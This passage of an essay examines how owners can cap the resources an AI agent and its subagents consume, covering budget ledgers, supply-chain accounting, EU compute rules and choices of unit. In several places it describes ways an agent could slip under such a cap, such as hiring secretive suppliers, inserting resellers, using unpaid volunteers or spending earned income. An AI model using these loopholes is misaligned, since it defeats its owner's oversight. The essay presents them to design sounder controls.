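The ceiling on irreversible effects covers harmful actions that take little effort, which a limit on effort misses. An agent with no allowance for irreversible effects couldn't press a button that cuts power to a million houses. But the ceiling depends on someone correctly labeling such actions as irreversible beforehand.

A rule that no subagent's ceiling may exceed its parent's is weaker than conservation, which keeps the subagents' combined use within the parent's allowance. If agent A may cause two irreversible effects and gives each of three subagents an allowance of two, it follows the weaker rule, but the subagents can cause six effects in total. An allowance that agents use up has to be divided among them or counted in one place. A depth limit doesn't need to be divided, because the length of one chain doesn't reduce the length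 allowed for another. But a depth limit alone still permits many agents. If every agent may start ten subagents and delegation may go three levels deep, the first agent can end up with 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 agents below it.

### Spending that may or may not have happened

Both Khan and Ye and Tan return unused budget for other work to use. If B finishes its transcription with 24 of its 30 GPU-hours, the remaining 6 can go to another agent. This is sensible when B's usage is known, and Zhu and Wang describe what happens when it isn't.

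In their example, a user authorises two payments, and a coordinator gives each of two workers, P and Q, a budget of one payment. Q makes its payment. P sends its request to the payment service but gets no reply, so the coordinator assumes that P has failed and takes its budget back. Q then uses that budget to make a second payment. But P's request was only delayed, and it now goes through as a third payment.

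| Step | Available | Unresolved | Spent in the ledger | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q pays | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P sends a request and gets no reply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The coordinator takes P's unit back | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q pays again | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| P's request goes through | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Every row of the ledger adds up to two, but the user has paid three times. The refund was a mistake because the coordinator had no way to distinguish a failed payment from a late one when it stopped waiting. Waiting longer would make a late payment less likely but could not rule one out.

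Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep uncertain spending charged. P's unit stays in the "unresolved" column until the payment service supplies either a receipt or proof that it never accepted the request and never will. Q's second request then fails for lack of budget, and the user pays twice. If neither comes, an administrator can write the unit off, but nobody can spend it again.

Their ledger has to balance after every step, including steps that end in a crash:

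available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Suppose that in the archive job, B runs the transcription in three batches of 10 GPU-hours each. Two batches finish, and B receives no information about the third. A has used its own 10 GPU-hours.

| Part of the ledger | What it holds | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Available | budget that an agent may still use or hand on | 10 |
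| In transit | budget on its way from one agent to another | 0 |
| Reserved | budget set aside for work not yet sent out | 0 |
| Quarantined | budget for work that may have happened | 10 |
| Committed | confirmed consumption | 30 |
| Forfeited | budget written off because nobody could settle what happened | 0 |
| Issued | the original cap | 50 |

A can give B the last 10 GPU-hours to repeat the third batch. If both attempts ran, the total is exactly 50 GPU-hours. If a receipt shows that the first attempt stopped after 7, those 7 move to "committed" and the other 3 become available again.

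The ledger in the payment example balanced, so balance alone isn't enough. Zhu and Wang also require every real payment or other effect to match exactly one entry. Then confirmed charges plus the maximum possible charge for everything unresolved never exceed the budget. This holds only if the service refuses to charge more than the reserved maximum and recognises repeated requests so that it doesn't pay twice.

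This safety can leave part of the budget unavailable for useful work. A service that never answers can tie up a worker's whole budget, and a badly behaved agent can waste its allowance on useless work without breaking any rule. Dividing the budget in advance has a similar effect, because an idle worker may hold units that a busy one needs. Sharing one pool would avoid this, but it fails when workers lose contact. Suppose the pool has enough left for one payment, and workers P and Q may each make it without asking. If they can't communicate, neither can tell whether the other has already paid, so both may pay. Each unit must therefore belong to one worker before contact is lost.

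Zhu and Wang searched all 16,592 reachable states of a small model with two budget units and two actors and found no violation. They also ran a prototype through ten crash and delay scenarios, killing its processes nine times, and it never exceeded the budget. When they restored the timeout refund, their checker detected the overspending. The prototype did not move budgets between separate databases or merge them, so the evidence for those operations is limited to the proof and the small models.

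### A helper with two parents

The induction proof assumed that each subagent has one parent, but real agents may share helpers. Suppose A has 20 GPU-hours for damaged pages and tells both B and another subagent, E, that they can use those hours. B and E each ask the same specialist for help, and each passes on a budget of 20. If the specialist adds the two figures, it gets a budget of 40 GPU-hours, although A had only 20 to give.

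Zhu and Wang prevent this by treating a budget as a set of units rather than a number, and recording each unit's origin. The combined size of two sets is the sum of their sizes minus the size of their overlap, which here gives 20 + 20 − 20 = 20. Their simpler rule is that a helper may merge two budgets only if they have no unit in common. If A had first split its 20 GPU-hours into 12 for B and 8 for E, the specialist could accept both and would correctly have 20. It could also keep the two budgets separate and charge each piece of work to one of them.

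Zhu and Wang weakened these checks in their model so that agents could merge budgets using old certificates, and four units of budget then produced eight live claims. Plain addition is therefore safe only where the delegation is a tree.

### The checkpoint that all spending must pass

All these guarantees depend on Zhu and Wang's formal assumption that an agent cannot spend without going through the ledger and the gateway in front of the outside service. If B had its own password for a cloud account, it could rent machines that never appeared in A's budget. The proof would still be correct, but it would not cover everything B did.

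In the archive job, the owner's checkpoint covers less than half of the computing:

| Consumption | Does it pass the owner's checkpoint? |
|---|---|
| A's 10 GPU-hours | yes |
| B's 30 GPU-hours | yes |
| A's payment to C | yes, as dollars |
| C's own 40 GPU-hours | no |
| D's 20 GPU-hours | no |
| The volunteers' 15 hours | no |

When A hires C, A spends dollars through the gateway and C uses GPU-hours elsewhere, so one resource is exchanged for another. Zhu and Wang forbid exchanging one budgeted resource for another unless someone has authorised a rate, but their ledger can apply that rule only to resources it tracks. The payment limits C's computing only to the extent that the price reflects how much computing C uses.

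C could report its own computing use to A. Zhu and Wang distinguish such self-reports from receipts issued by a service and from authoritative records that anyone can query. A ledger based on self-reports can be consistent, but that doesn't guarantee that it matches real consumption. If C reports 25 GPU-hours after using 40, A's accounts will add up but understate C's use by 15 GPU-hours.

For the guarantee to cover C, C would have to accept a budget from A and run its work through a checkpoint that A's owner trusts. A and B have used 40 of the 50 GPU-hours, so C could receive at most 10, and the checkpoint would stop it long before it finished the index. C would also have to give D part of those 10 GPU-hours and get D to accept a checkpoint, because A has no dealings with D and can't arrange this itself.

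No meter tracks the volunteers' work. A gateway on A's outgoing messages could limit how many pages A sends them, but not how long they spend on each page.

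## How far along the supply chain to count

The archive example stops at D, but the supply chain continues. D's processors run on electricity from a power station, and the factory that made them uses machines from other factories. Upstream consumption is everything that suppliers, and their suppliers in turn, use up to make the agent's work possible. Downstream consumption is what people and machines use up later because of what the agent produced, such as the computing used for every search of the finished archive.

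Indirect consumption has no natural end, either upstream or downstream. Power stations buy software, software firms buy computing, and computing firms buy power, so anyone who traces the suppliers keeps coming back to the same industries. Downstream, an agent's search may lead a historian to write a book, which a printer then uses paper and electricity to produce. An owner who wants to limit indirect consumption has to stop counting somewhere or find a way to add up the rest without tracing it.

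### Adding up an endless chain

Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, can add up the resources used along an endless chain of suppliers. It starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other to make a dollar's worth of product.

Imagine an economy with only two industries, software and computing. For every $1 of software it sells, the software industry buys $0.10 of software and $0.30 of computing. For every $1 of computing, the computing industry buys $0.20 of software and $0.10 of computing. Each column of this matrix lists one industry's purchases (the bold letter distinguishes it from agent A):

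**A** = [[0.1, 0.2], [0.3, 0.1]]

A customer orders $100 of software and no computing, so the final demand is **y** = (100, 0). Total output **x** has to cover the order plus everything the industries buy from each other:

**x** = **Ax** + **y**, and therefore **x** = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹**y**,

where **I** is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The answer is **x** = (120, 40), so an order for $100 of software requires $120 of software and $40 of computing altogether. If software firms use 0.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per dollar of sales and computing firms use 2, then **r** = (0.5, 2) and the total is **r**·**x** = 60 + 80 = 140 kWh.

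The expansion (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ = **I** + **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … splits the same total into tiers. Tier 0 is the firm that fills the order, tier 1 its suppliers, tier 2 their suppliers, and so on.

| Tier | Software sold ($) | Computing sold ($) | kWh in this tier | kWh so far | Share still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 64.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 65 | 115 | 17.9% |
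| 2 | 7 | 6 | 15.5 | 130.5 | 6.8% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 6.35 | 136.85 | 2.3% |
| All | 120 | 40 | | 140 | 0% |

The supply chain never ends, but its total is finite because firms pay their suppliers out of what their customers pay them. In this economy, no industry spends more than 40 cents of each dollar of sales on supplies, so total sales fall from $100 in tier 0 to $40 in tier 1, $13 in tier 2 and $4.60 in tier 3.

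The last column is the truncation error, the share of the total that a count misses by stopping early. A job that used 140 kWh would pass a cap of 135 kWh if the count stopped after tier 2, because the count would show only 130.5 kWh.

Real supply chains are harder to trace. A life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, usually relies on data about individual processes and stops where data are unavailable or the inputs look small. In *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, Lenzen (2000) found that the resulting truncation error varies between products but can be around 50%. Input-output estimates are rough, but Lenzen argued that their errors are often smaller than the truncation error of a process study that traces suppliers to the third tier.

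*Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis* (Ward, Wenz and colleagues, 2018) showed that such estimates depend heavily on modelling choices, so 50% shouldn't be applied everywhere. It also showed that stricter cut-off rules did little to reduce the error. This can happen when many small inputs add up. If a product has 200 inputs that each make up 0.4% of its total, a rule that ignores inputs below 1% leaves out 80% of the total.

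Input-output analysis avoids this because it includes every industry, but it gives only averages. Even if C's machines use half as much electricity as a typical firm's, the table gives the same figure for C as for everyone else. Standard tables also treat machines and buildings as final purchases instead of supplies, so they omit the making of D's processors unless someone adds it.

### Ninety-five per cent of an unknown total

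Companies have the same difficulty with Scope 3, which covers emissions elsewhere in their value chains. The GHG Protocol's 2011 Scope 3 Standard requires companies that use it to account for all of these emissions and to justify anything they leave out. It doesn't limit how much they may leave out, and some companies have excluded whole categories as insignificant or beyond their influence.

GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress report from March, contains a draft rule that would make companies report at least 95% of their "required" emissions, which the standard lists for each category. Under GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026), the rule will become part of a single corporate standard published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

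To show that it had left out no more than 5%, a company would have to estimate all its required emissions every year, except negligible ones. It could use any method, even if it had data for a better one. For example, it could use a "hotspot analysis", a rough estimate that can be based on spending and input-output tables. Negligible emissions, such as those from making its paper clips and staples, would still count towards the 5%.

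The working group considered thresholds from 80% to 100%, and 87% of its members supported the 95% rule. An auditor can check a number more easily than a claim that a source is insignificant, and companies can still concentrate on their largest sources. The rule limits all exclusions together to 5% of the total. If a product has 200 small inputs that each account for 0.4%, a company could leave out 12 of them, or 4.8%, but not all 200.

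A company needs to know the total before it can show that it has reported 95% of it. The working group discussed the objection that a company that has already estimated its exclusions might as well report them, making the exclusion rule redundant. The draft's answer is that the estimate can be much cruder than the reported figures. How crude it can safely be depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a company reports 95 tonnes and estimates that it has left out 5. If it has really left out 10, it has reported 90.5% of the total, which is close to the required 95%. If it has overlooked a whole branch of its supply chain and left out 95 tonnes, it has reported only half.

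The total also depends on the list of required emissions, which the working group is still revising. The group has not decided, for example, whether to include the manufacture of the machines, vehicles and buildings that suppliers use. If including it added 20 tonnes to a true total of 100, a company that reported 95 tonnes would go from reporting 95% of the total to reporting 79%, with no change in its emissions.

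A company can settle for an upper limit on the energy use it hasn't counted instead of finding the exact total. Suppose that no industry spends more than a share *s* of its sales on suppliers, that none uses more than *q* kWh per dollar of sales, and that the last tier counted had sales of *T* dollars. All the later tiers together can then have sales of at most *T*(*s* + *s*² + …) = *Ts*/(1 − *s*) dollars, so they use at most *qTs*/(1 − *s*) kWh.

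In the two-industry example, *s* is 0.4 and *q* is 2. After tier 3, *T* is $4.60, so the missing part is at most 6.1 kWh and the total is at most 143 kWh. The 136.85 kWh already counted is therefore at least 95.7% of the total, and the company can stop. After tier 2, it could have proved only that it had counted at least 88%. The company still needs reliable values of *s* and *q* for every industry in the chain, but nobody has to identify the suppliers.

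An owner can also use an account that includes at least 95% of the total to enforce a strict cap, because the total can't be more than the account divided by 0.95. To keep the total within 50 GPU-hours, the owner can cap the account at 47.5 GPU-hours.

### Gillenwater's narrower boundary

Gillenwater thinks that Scope 3 is trying to measure something that nobody has defined. No objective test can tell a company when it has included its whole value chain, so 95% of that chain has no objective meaning either. Besides comparability between companies that outsource and companies that don't, four principles would guide Gillenwater's lists of the processes that each industry must count:

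- The process should have a close physical connection to the company's own operations. Direct suppliers and their suppliers matter more than firms five or more tiers away.
- Most companies in the industry should be able to identify the process and collect data on it without extreme effort.
- Its emissions should be large relative to the direct emissions of a typical company in the industry.
- Optionally, no two companies in the industry should count the same emissions, so that their accounts add up to an industry total.

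Gillenwater leaves coal mining and natural gas extraction outside the boundary of a utility that supplies electricity and gas. Few utilities would take over those operations, and utilities are unlikely to have data on individual mines or wells. The company would record any reductions it causes outside its boundary in a separate statement.

The main advantage is that the total would respond to what the company does, while an estimate based on spending may not. Suppose the customer in the two-industry example switches to a software supplier that charges $120 instead of $100 but causes half as much electricity use along its supply chain. Actual use falls from 140 kWh to 70 kWh, but an estimate that multiplies spending by the industry average rises to 168 kWh. GHG Protocol's draft would require companies to show which type of data each figure comes from. This would alert readers to the problem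 but leave the estimate at 168 kWh.

Gillenwater also argues that accountability requires a small, clearly defined group of companies to be responsible for each emissions source. Under Scope 3, a large and unknown number of companies, most of which don't know of each other, can all be responsible for the same source.

A narrow boundary can leave out something important. Critics of the proposal could say that it would let oil companies ignore the emissions from burning their fuel. Gillenwater replies that several governments already require fuel suppliers to report the carbon in what they sell, and that oil companies could publish this figure in an additional statement. This works for fuel because regulators know about the problem and the carbon is easy to calculate, but neither is generally true of the consumption an AI agent causes.

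GHG Protocol's draft moves in the other direction. It adds a category for "facilitated" activities, which a company helps to bring about and earns money from without ever owning or running them. An activity belongs there if it meets three conditions:

1. The company's services, products or infrastructure enable, initiate or influence it.
2. The company doesn't own or directly operate it at any point.
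3. The company receives a recorded payment from it.

A broker who arranges the sale of a shipload of oil meets all three conditions. The broker's fee depends entirely on the sale, yet under current rules the broker has no way to account for the oil's emissions. The draft would make it optional for brokers, booking agents and online marketplaces to report emissions from the sales they arrange. But it would require a pipeline operator to count the emissions from producing and burning the fuel in its pipes, even though others own the fuel.

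The working group made most of the category optional because the idea is new and there are few methods for calculating these emissions. It considered making the category mandatory for companies that earn more than 20% of their income this way. It also considered whether a company should report all of the facilitated emissions or only a fraction. The draft recommends reporting the full amount and lets the company add a separate figure proportional to its economic stake.

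Gillenwater's approach is better for judging what a company does about emissions it can trace, and GHG Protocol's is better for finding what it has left out. A cap has to do some of both. A narrow boundary gives an agent prompt and fairly accurate feedback, but the agent can also see from it which consumption won't count toward the cap. It may be safest to measure the nearby part of the supply chain and add a deliberately high estimate for the rest.

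### A boundary already written for AI

European regulators have had to make a similar decision about which computing counts towards training an AI model. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model may pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to include in that total.

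The general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the operations that adjust the model's parameters. It also includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, unless the data are publicly accessible. Computing used to generate data that the developer later discards also counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10.

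The European Commission lists several kinds of computing that developers can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell them apart from other public data
- testing the model without improving it
- research and failed experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them
- training a "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a new one, a process called distillation
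- training auxiliary models, such as those that score the new model's answers during training.

This boundary depends on how the computing contributes, not on which company did it or how many tiers up the supply chain it was. It includes the computing when a developer pays another firm to generate private data, but a developer that publishes its synthetic data can leave out the computing that produced them. It also leaves a gap in distillation, where the developer counts the computing the parent model used to generate private data but not the much larger amount that may have gone into training the parent.

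The distinction between discarded samples and failed experiments is also hard to maintain when AI agents do the research. A failed experiment may be as necessary to the final model as the 90 rejected samples were. The Commission exempts experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans", so it is unclear how to treat experiments that help through lessons learnt by an AI agent.

Developers can calculate the total from records of chip use or from the size of the model and its training data. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 10²³ operations at a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 50% utilisation. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. If C's report of 40 GPU-hours had the same margin, C could have used between 28 and 52, and a cautious owner would record 52 in A's account.

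According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Four companies could each add 30% and all stay below this threshold, despite adding 120% in total.

The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and the Commission can now fine developers who don't comply. A separate package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Commission's list of exclusions may change as technology develops.

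A cap on an agent's resource use can count discarded samples, as the Commission does. If B transcribes a page ten times and keeps the best version, all ten attempts should count. The cap should also count failed experiments, which the Commission exempts because it wants to know how capable a model is. A cap limits what an agent uses, and a failed attempt uses as much computing as a successful one.

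### Whether D's work counts

D's 20 GPU-hours are a fifth of the archive job's total, so a 95% rule would include them. If D had used only 4, its share would have been 4.8% of a total of 84, small enough to leave out.

Gillenwater's principles support the same conclusion, with one complication. D processes data from the archive itself, which is about as close a connection as a digital service can have, and its 20 GPU-hours are half of what A and B use together. But A never deals with D and may not know it exists. If C won't identify its suppliers, the data principle suggests leaving D out, and an agent under a cap could then lower its counted total by choosing secretive suppliers.

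The owner can prevent this by counting unknown suppliers' resource use at a high default rate. If A pays C $160 and a GPU-hour costs at least $2, C and all the suppliers behind it can have used at most 80 GPU-hours in total. A's account would then show 120 GPU-hours, with 40 for A and B and 80 for C and its suppliers, instead of the true 100. C can lower the figure by supplying records for itself and D, so hiring C uses up more of the cap if it keeps those records secret.

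How far to count beyond D depends on the resource. A power station uses a lot of fuel but hardly any GPU-hours, so a count of GPU-hours can reasonably stop at D. A count of energy has to go further, because generating the electricity and making the processors both take energy. It is less clear whether to count the training of the models that B, C and D use. The EU rule on distillation would leave it out. Including it would require some way to divide one training run among millions of later jobs.

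### What others do with the agent's work

The agent's payment limits how much its suppliers can use. Nothing similar limits downstream consumption, because people can spend their own money using the agent's work.

A may have spent less than one GPU-hour writing the program that rebuilds the archive's index every night. Each run uses half a GPU-hour, so if 200 other archives adopt the program, together they will use 100 GPU-hours a night, as much as the whole archive job, and 182,500 GPU-hours over five years.

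The carbon rules treat such cases unevenly. The 2011 Scope 3 Standard requires a car company to count a car's expected lifetime fuel use in the year of sale. For software licences, GHG Protocol's draft would allow but not require a company to report emissions from the activities that the licence makes possible, and it gives no method for calculating them.

The draft also lets companies leave out downstream emissions from an "intermediate" product, one that other firms turn into something else, if they can't reasonably estimate them. A product with hundreds of possible uses might qualify. This exclusion is separate from the 5% allowance, so it has no upper limit. To discourage companies from leaving emissions out too readily, the draft lists ways to estimate them, such as market research and standard scenarios. Applied to agents, the rule would still favour general tools over specialised ones.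 A's index program would count because it has one predictable use, but a general programming library might not, even if it led to far more computing.

An introduction is an even more extreme case. Suppose A learns that one firm has land and another has processors, and sends both a short message suggesting they talk. The firms then build a data centre that supplies 500,000 GPU-hours in its first year. The draft's definition of a facilitated activity would include the data centre if A's owner received a commission, but exclude it if A made the introduction for free. A recorded payment helps an auditor find the connection, but it does not change how much the data centre consumes.

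Counting only the owner's economic share doesn't solve the problem either. If the owner received 0.1% of the value of the deal, A's account would record 500 GPU-hours for the first year, ten times its cap. A would exceed its cap by sending a single message, although it couldn't have known whether the firms would reply.

### Comparing the cut-offs

Counting could stop after a certain number of tiers, once it covers a certain share of the total, at the limit of what the agent could have foreseen, or after a certain time. This table applies each rule to the three difficult cases.

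| Cut-off | D's 20 GPU-hours | The index program | The introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tier beyond A and its subagents | out | the 200 archives count, their visitors don't | the two firms count, their customers don't |
| At least 95% of the total | in | in, if anyone can estimate the total | in, if anyone can estimate the total |
| What A could have foreseen | in, if firms like C usually buy in processing | in, to the extent that wide use was likely | probably out |
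| The first 30 days | in | 3,000 GPU-hours | probably out |

A tier limit is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to evade. A could hire a reseller that uses almost no computing and passes the order to C. C would then be two tiers away and D three, so the count would fall from 80 GPU-hours to about 40. Gillenwater's supply-chain diagram suggests a remedy, since it can include a second-tier supplier while leaving out a first-tier firm that does little to the product. But somebody then has to decide which firms are only intermediaries.

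A cutoff by share works well for the reseller because it doesn't depend on the order in which firms appear. However, it allows large omissions from large jobs. Leaving out 5% of the archive job omits 5 GPU-hours, but leaving out 5% of a job that uses 10 million GPU-hours omits 500,000. Downstream, there is no fixed total from which to calculate the 95% while people are still using the program.

Foreseeability seems fairer, since it doesn't blame A for a surprising result. An owner can calculate expected consumption by multiplying each possible amount by its probability. If A's message had a 1% chance of leading to the data centre, the expected consumption in the first year would be 5,000 GPU-hours, still a hundred times the cap. The owner could tell A to ignore outcomes with a probability below 5%, but A's message would then count as zero, and so would each of a thousand similar messages,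 even though together they would probably lead to about ten data centres.

This rule also gives A a reason not to find out what its work will lead to. The owner could instead judge A by what a competent agent would have expected, whether or not A thought about it. But as agents get better at prediction, that standard would count more resource use against them for the same action.

A time limit is practical because the count eventually ends, but it leaves out any later use. If the index program first runs on the thirty-first day, a 30-day limit counts nothing. Even if the program starts running immediately, the limit misses more than 98% of its use over five years. A longer limit counts more, but the owner waits longer for a final figure. A cap has to work before A publishes the program, so the owner needs a forecast whether the limit is short or long.

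High default estimates can make up for the upstream cut-offs, because A's payments limit what its suppliers can use. Downstream use has no such limit, and the owner can't recall a program once other people have copies. It makes more sense to require the owner's approval before A publishes a program or brings two firms together than to count either action against a budget of 50 GPU-hours.

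## Compute, energy, money and people's time as units

Every count of the archive job so far has been in GPU-hours. GPU-hours leave out the volunteers' time, and they count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one that does several times as much work. A's owner could set the cap in kilowatt-hours, dollars or hours of people's time instead, but each of these also leaves something out. The choice of unit can change which of two ways of doing a job appears to use less.

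Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, imagine a small model that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and a large one that does so 99% of the time. The small model uses a tenth as much energy per step. A task succeeds only if every step does. If *p* is the chance that a step succeeds, *e* is the energy per step and every attempt runs through all *n* steps, the average energy used per completed task, including failed attempts, is *ne*/*p*ⁿ. By this formula, the small model saves energy only on tasks of up to about 55 steps.

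Suppose the large model uses 1 watt-hour (Wh) and costs 1 cent per step, while the small one uses 0.1 Wh and costs 0.2 cents. A completed 50-step task then takes, on average:

| Model | Attempts | Energy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13.0 | 65 Wh | $1.30 |
| Large | 1.7 | 83 Wh | $0.83 |

A cap of 75 Wh would favour the small model, while a cap of $1 would favour the large one. Siraj and Barbati also measured how much GPU energy 15 real models used. On 100-step tasks, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much energy per completed task as one with 8 billion.

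### Separate ceilings or one total

An owner who cares about several resources can set a separate ceiling for each or combine them into one figure. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) records the resources, money and risk of every event in a run as separate numbers, because none of the three predicts the others. For example, deleting a database is risky but can take an agent very few tokens.

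A combined cap needs an exchange rate for each resource. If *w*ᵢ is the rate for resource *i*, *c*ᵢ is the amount used and *L* is the cap, the rule is Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ≤ *L*. An owner who would accept 50 GPU-hours and 15 hours of people's time, and values them at $2 and $20 an hour, would set *L* at $400.

| Plan | GPU-hours | People's hours | Combined | Separate ceilings | One total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
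| Both ceilings reached | 50 | 15 | $400 | within | within |
| Less checking by people | 170 | 3 | $400 | over | within |
| More checking by people | 10 | 19 | $400 | over | within |

In the second plan, saving 12 hours of people's time offsets 120 extra GPU-hours. An agent that used none of people's time could reach 200 GPU-hours, four times the separate ceiling. The result also depends heavily on the rate at which the owner values people's time. At $10 an hour, the same 12 hours would offset only 60 extra GPU-hours.

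This flexibility is useful if the owner doesn't mind which resource the agent uses. Separate ceilings would stop a job that needed 51 GPU-hours and one hour of checking, which seems needlessly strict. But an owner who wants to limit what an agent can bring about probably does mind, because saving volunteers' time doesn't make a large amount of computing any less powerful. Such an owner can set both a combined limit and a ceiling on each resource.

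Separate ceilings have a weakness too, because they don't limit any resource the owner forgot to list. Ye and Tan's table, for example, leaves out energy and people's time.

### What a price already includes

Money is the strongest candidate for a single unit. In the long run, a firm's price has to cover what it pays its suppliers, whose prices have to cover what they pay theirs. In a competitive market, the firm can't charge much more than its costs, because its customers would go elsewhere. Its price is therefore close to the cost of everything the whole supply chain used, including a normal return on capital.

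Here is the archive job with invented prices, at $2 per GPU-hour:

| Cost | Dollars | How A's owner pays it |
|---|---|---|
| A's and B's 40 GPU-hours | 80 | directly |
| C's own 40 GPU-hours | 80 | in C's invoice |
| C's staff, other costs and profit | 30 | in C's invoice |
| D's 20 GPU-hours | 40 | in C's invoice, through D's price |
| D's staff, other costs and profit | 10 | in C's invoice, through D's price |
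| Total | 240 | |

The owner needs only two figures, $80 for A and B and $160 for C, which total $240. At these prices the cap of 50 GPU-hours becomes $100, so the job is well over it. If A had done everything itself in 100 GPU-hours, the bill would have been $200, which is also over the cap. The $40 difference is what C and D add for staff, other costs and profit. A spending cap therefore comes much closer to passing the outsourcing-neutrality test than a meter on A and B does.

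This works even for an endless supply chain. In the earlier two-industry example, an order for $100 of software led to $120 of software sales and $40 of computing sales. Software firms pass 40 cents of each dollar to suppliers and keep 60 cents for wages, profits and other costs, while computing firms keep 70 cents. Together, the firms keep 0.6 × 120 + 0.7 × 40 = $100, which is the price of the order.

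A price doesn't show which resources a firm used, though. C's $160 could pay for 80 GPU-hours or for eight hours of somebody's work at $20. The same use of resources can also cost different amounts depending on the model version, the date and the billing rules, as Liu and Li note. If the price of a GPU-hour halves, a $100 cap allows twice as much computing, so an owner who wants to limit computing has to revise the cap regularly.

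### What a price leaves out

The volunteers' 15 hours add nothing to the job's $240 cost. At $20 an hour, they would add $300, more than the rest of the job cost. A spending cap therefore encourages an agent to find people who will work for free.

The owner can set a separate ceiling on volunteers' unpaid time. The owner could instead charge A's account an invented wage for that time, but the choice of wage would decide whether many jobs fit within the cap. The owner can estimate the hours from the number of pages A sends out. At three minutes a page, 15 hours is 300 pages.

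Subsidies cause a smaller version of the same problem. If C's investors let it charge $100 for work that costs $160, A's account omits $60 of consumption. It also omits harm to people outside the deal, such as those who breathe smoke from the power station that supplies D.

Credit can defeat a cap by delaying when spending is counted. Suppose C gives A 30 days to pay. If the owner's meter records payments, it shows $80 when the job finishes, which is below the $100 cap, although A already owes another $160. The meter should record a purchase when A commits to it. If A borrows to pay, the purchase should still count in full, and only the interest should count when A repays the loan.

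### Free websites

Reading a public web page costs an agent almost nothing, but the site's owner pays for machines, bandwidth and staff. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots made up only about 35% of page views for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Bandwidth for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting images for AI models.

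Bots cost the Wikimedia Foundation more per visit because of how it stores its pages. According to its *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, the foundation has two main data centres and five smaller ones that keep copies of pages for nearby readers. People tend to read the same popular pages, so a nearby copy is often available. Bots also request pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests have to travel to a main data centre. The two percentages suggest that a bot's page view causes roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. The percentages don't separate agents working on tasks from crawlers gathering training data.

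Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation attributes millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries to OpenAI's agents. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation also said that its employees increasingly had to clean up after AI agents. An account of what the agents' owner spent would not include these effects on the foundation.

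It is often hard to tell who caused a particular use of resources. A ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's issue tracker, describes five days in April when several users overloaded the query service for Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. Automatic protections failed and staff had to step in, but the ticket doesn't identify the users as AI agents. Another Phabricator ticket, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), describes a similar problem that engineers first traced to a group of scrapers, programs that copy web pages. The service's data kept falling further behind even after the engineers limited the scrapers' requests.

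The host's choices can also affect how many requests scrapers make. In a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues, HaeB, a member of the Signpost team that republished it, pointed out that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to request them one at a time. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that is available in bulk.

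A site can make these costs part of an agent's spending by charging for access. *Mining the commons* describes the foundation's paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. The deals can be read as cost recovery, but the paper also compares them to fencing off common land. A charge for each request would work well with a spending cap, whereas under a flat monthly fee each extra request is still free.

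The other option is to set a limit in the host's own unit. HaeB quotes a Wikimedia policy that asks bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second, which is 270 gigabytes a day. This limit protects the site from any single bot that obeys it, but a thousand obedient agents could still overload the site together. An agent's owner can also cap requests to free sites and divide that cap among the subagents like any other budget.

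### Money that the agent earns

An agent that can sell things can pay for more consumption out of its income. Suppose agent A has a spending cap of $100, and its owner subtracts income from spending. A buys $100 of computing, sells what it makes for $110, spends the $110, and keeps earning 10% every round. After ten rounds it has spent $1,594, enough for 797 GPU-hours at $2 each. The owner never supplied more than $100, and A's net spending is below zero.

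The cap should therefore apply to gross spending, meaning every purchase, wherever the money came from. A would then have to stop after the first round. A customer's payment makes the owner richer, but it doesn't replace the electricity A has used. A cap on net spending limits the owner's losses, which may be enough for an owner who only wants to control costs.

The objection to a gross cap is that it makes ordinary trading look much larger than the amount at risk. An agent that runs a shop might buy $1,000 of stock every week and sell all of it. It would spend $52,000 a year, although the owner never risks more than about $1,000 at a time. The owner can give such an agent a higher cap, which at least makes the size of the business a deliberate choice.

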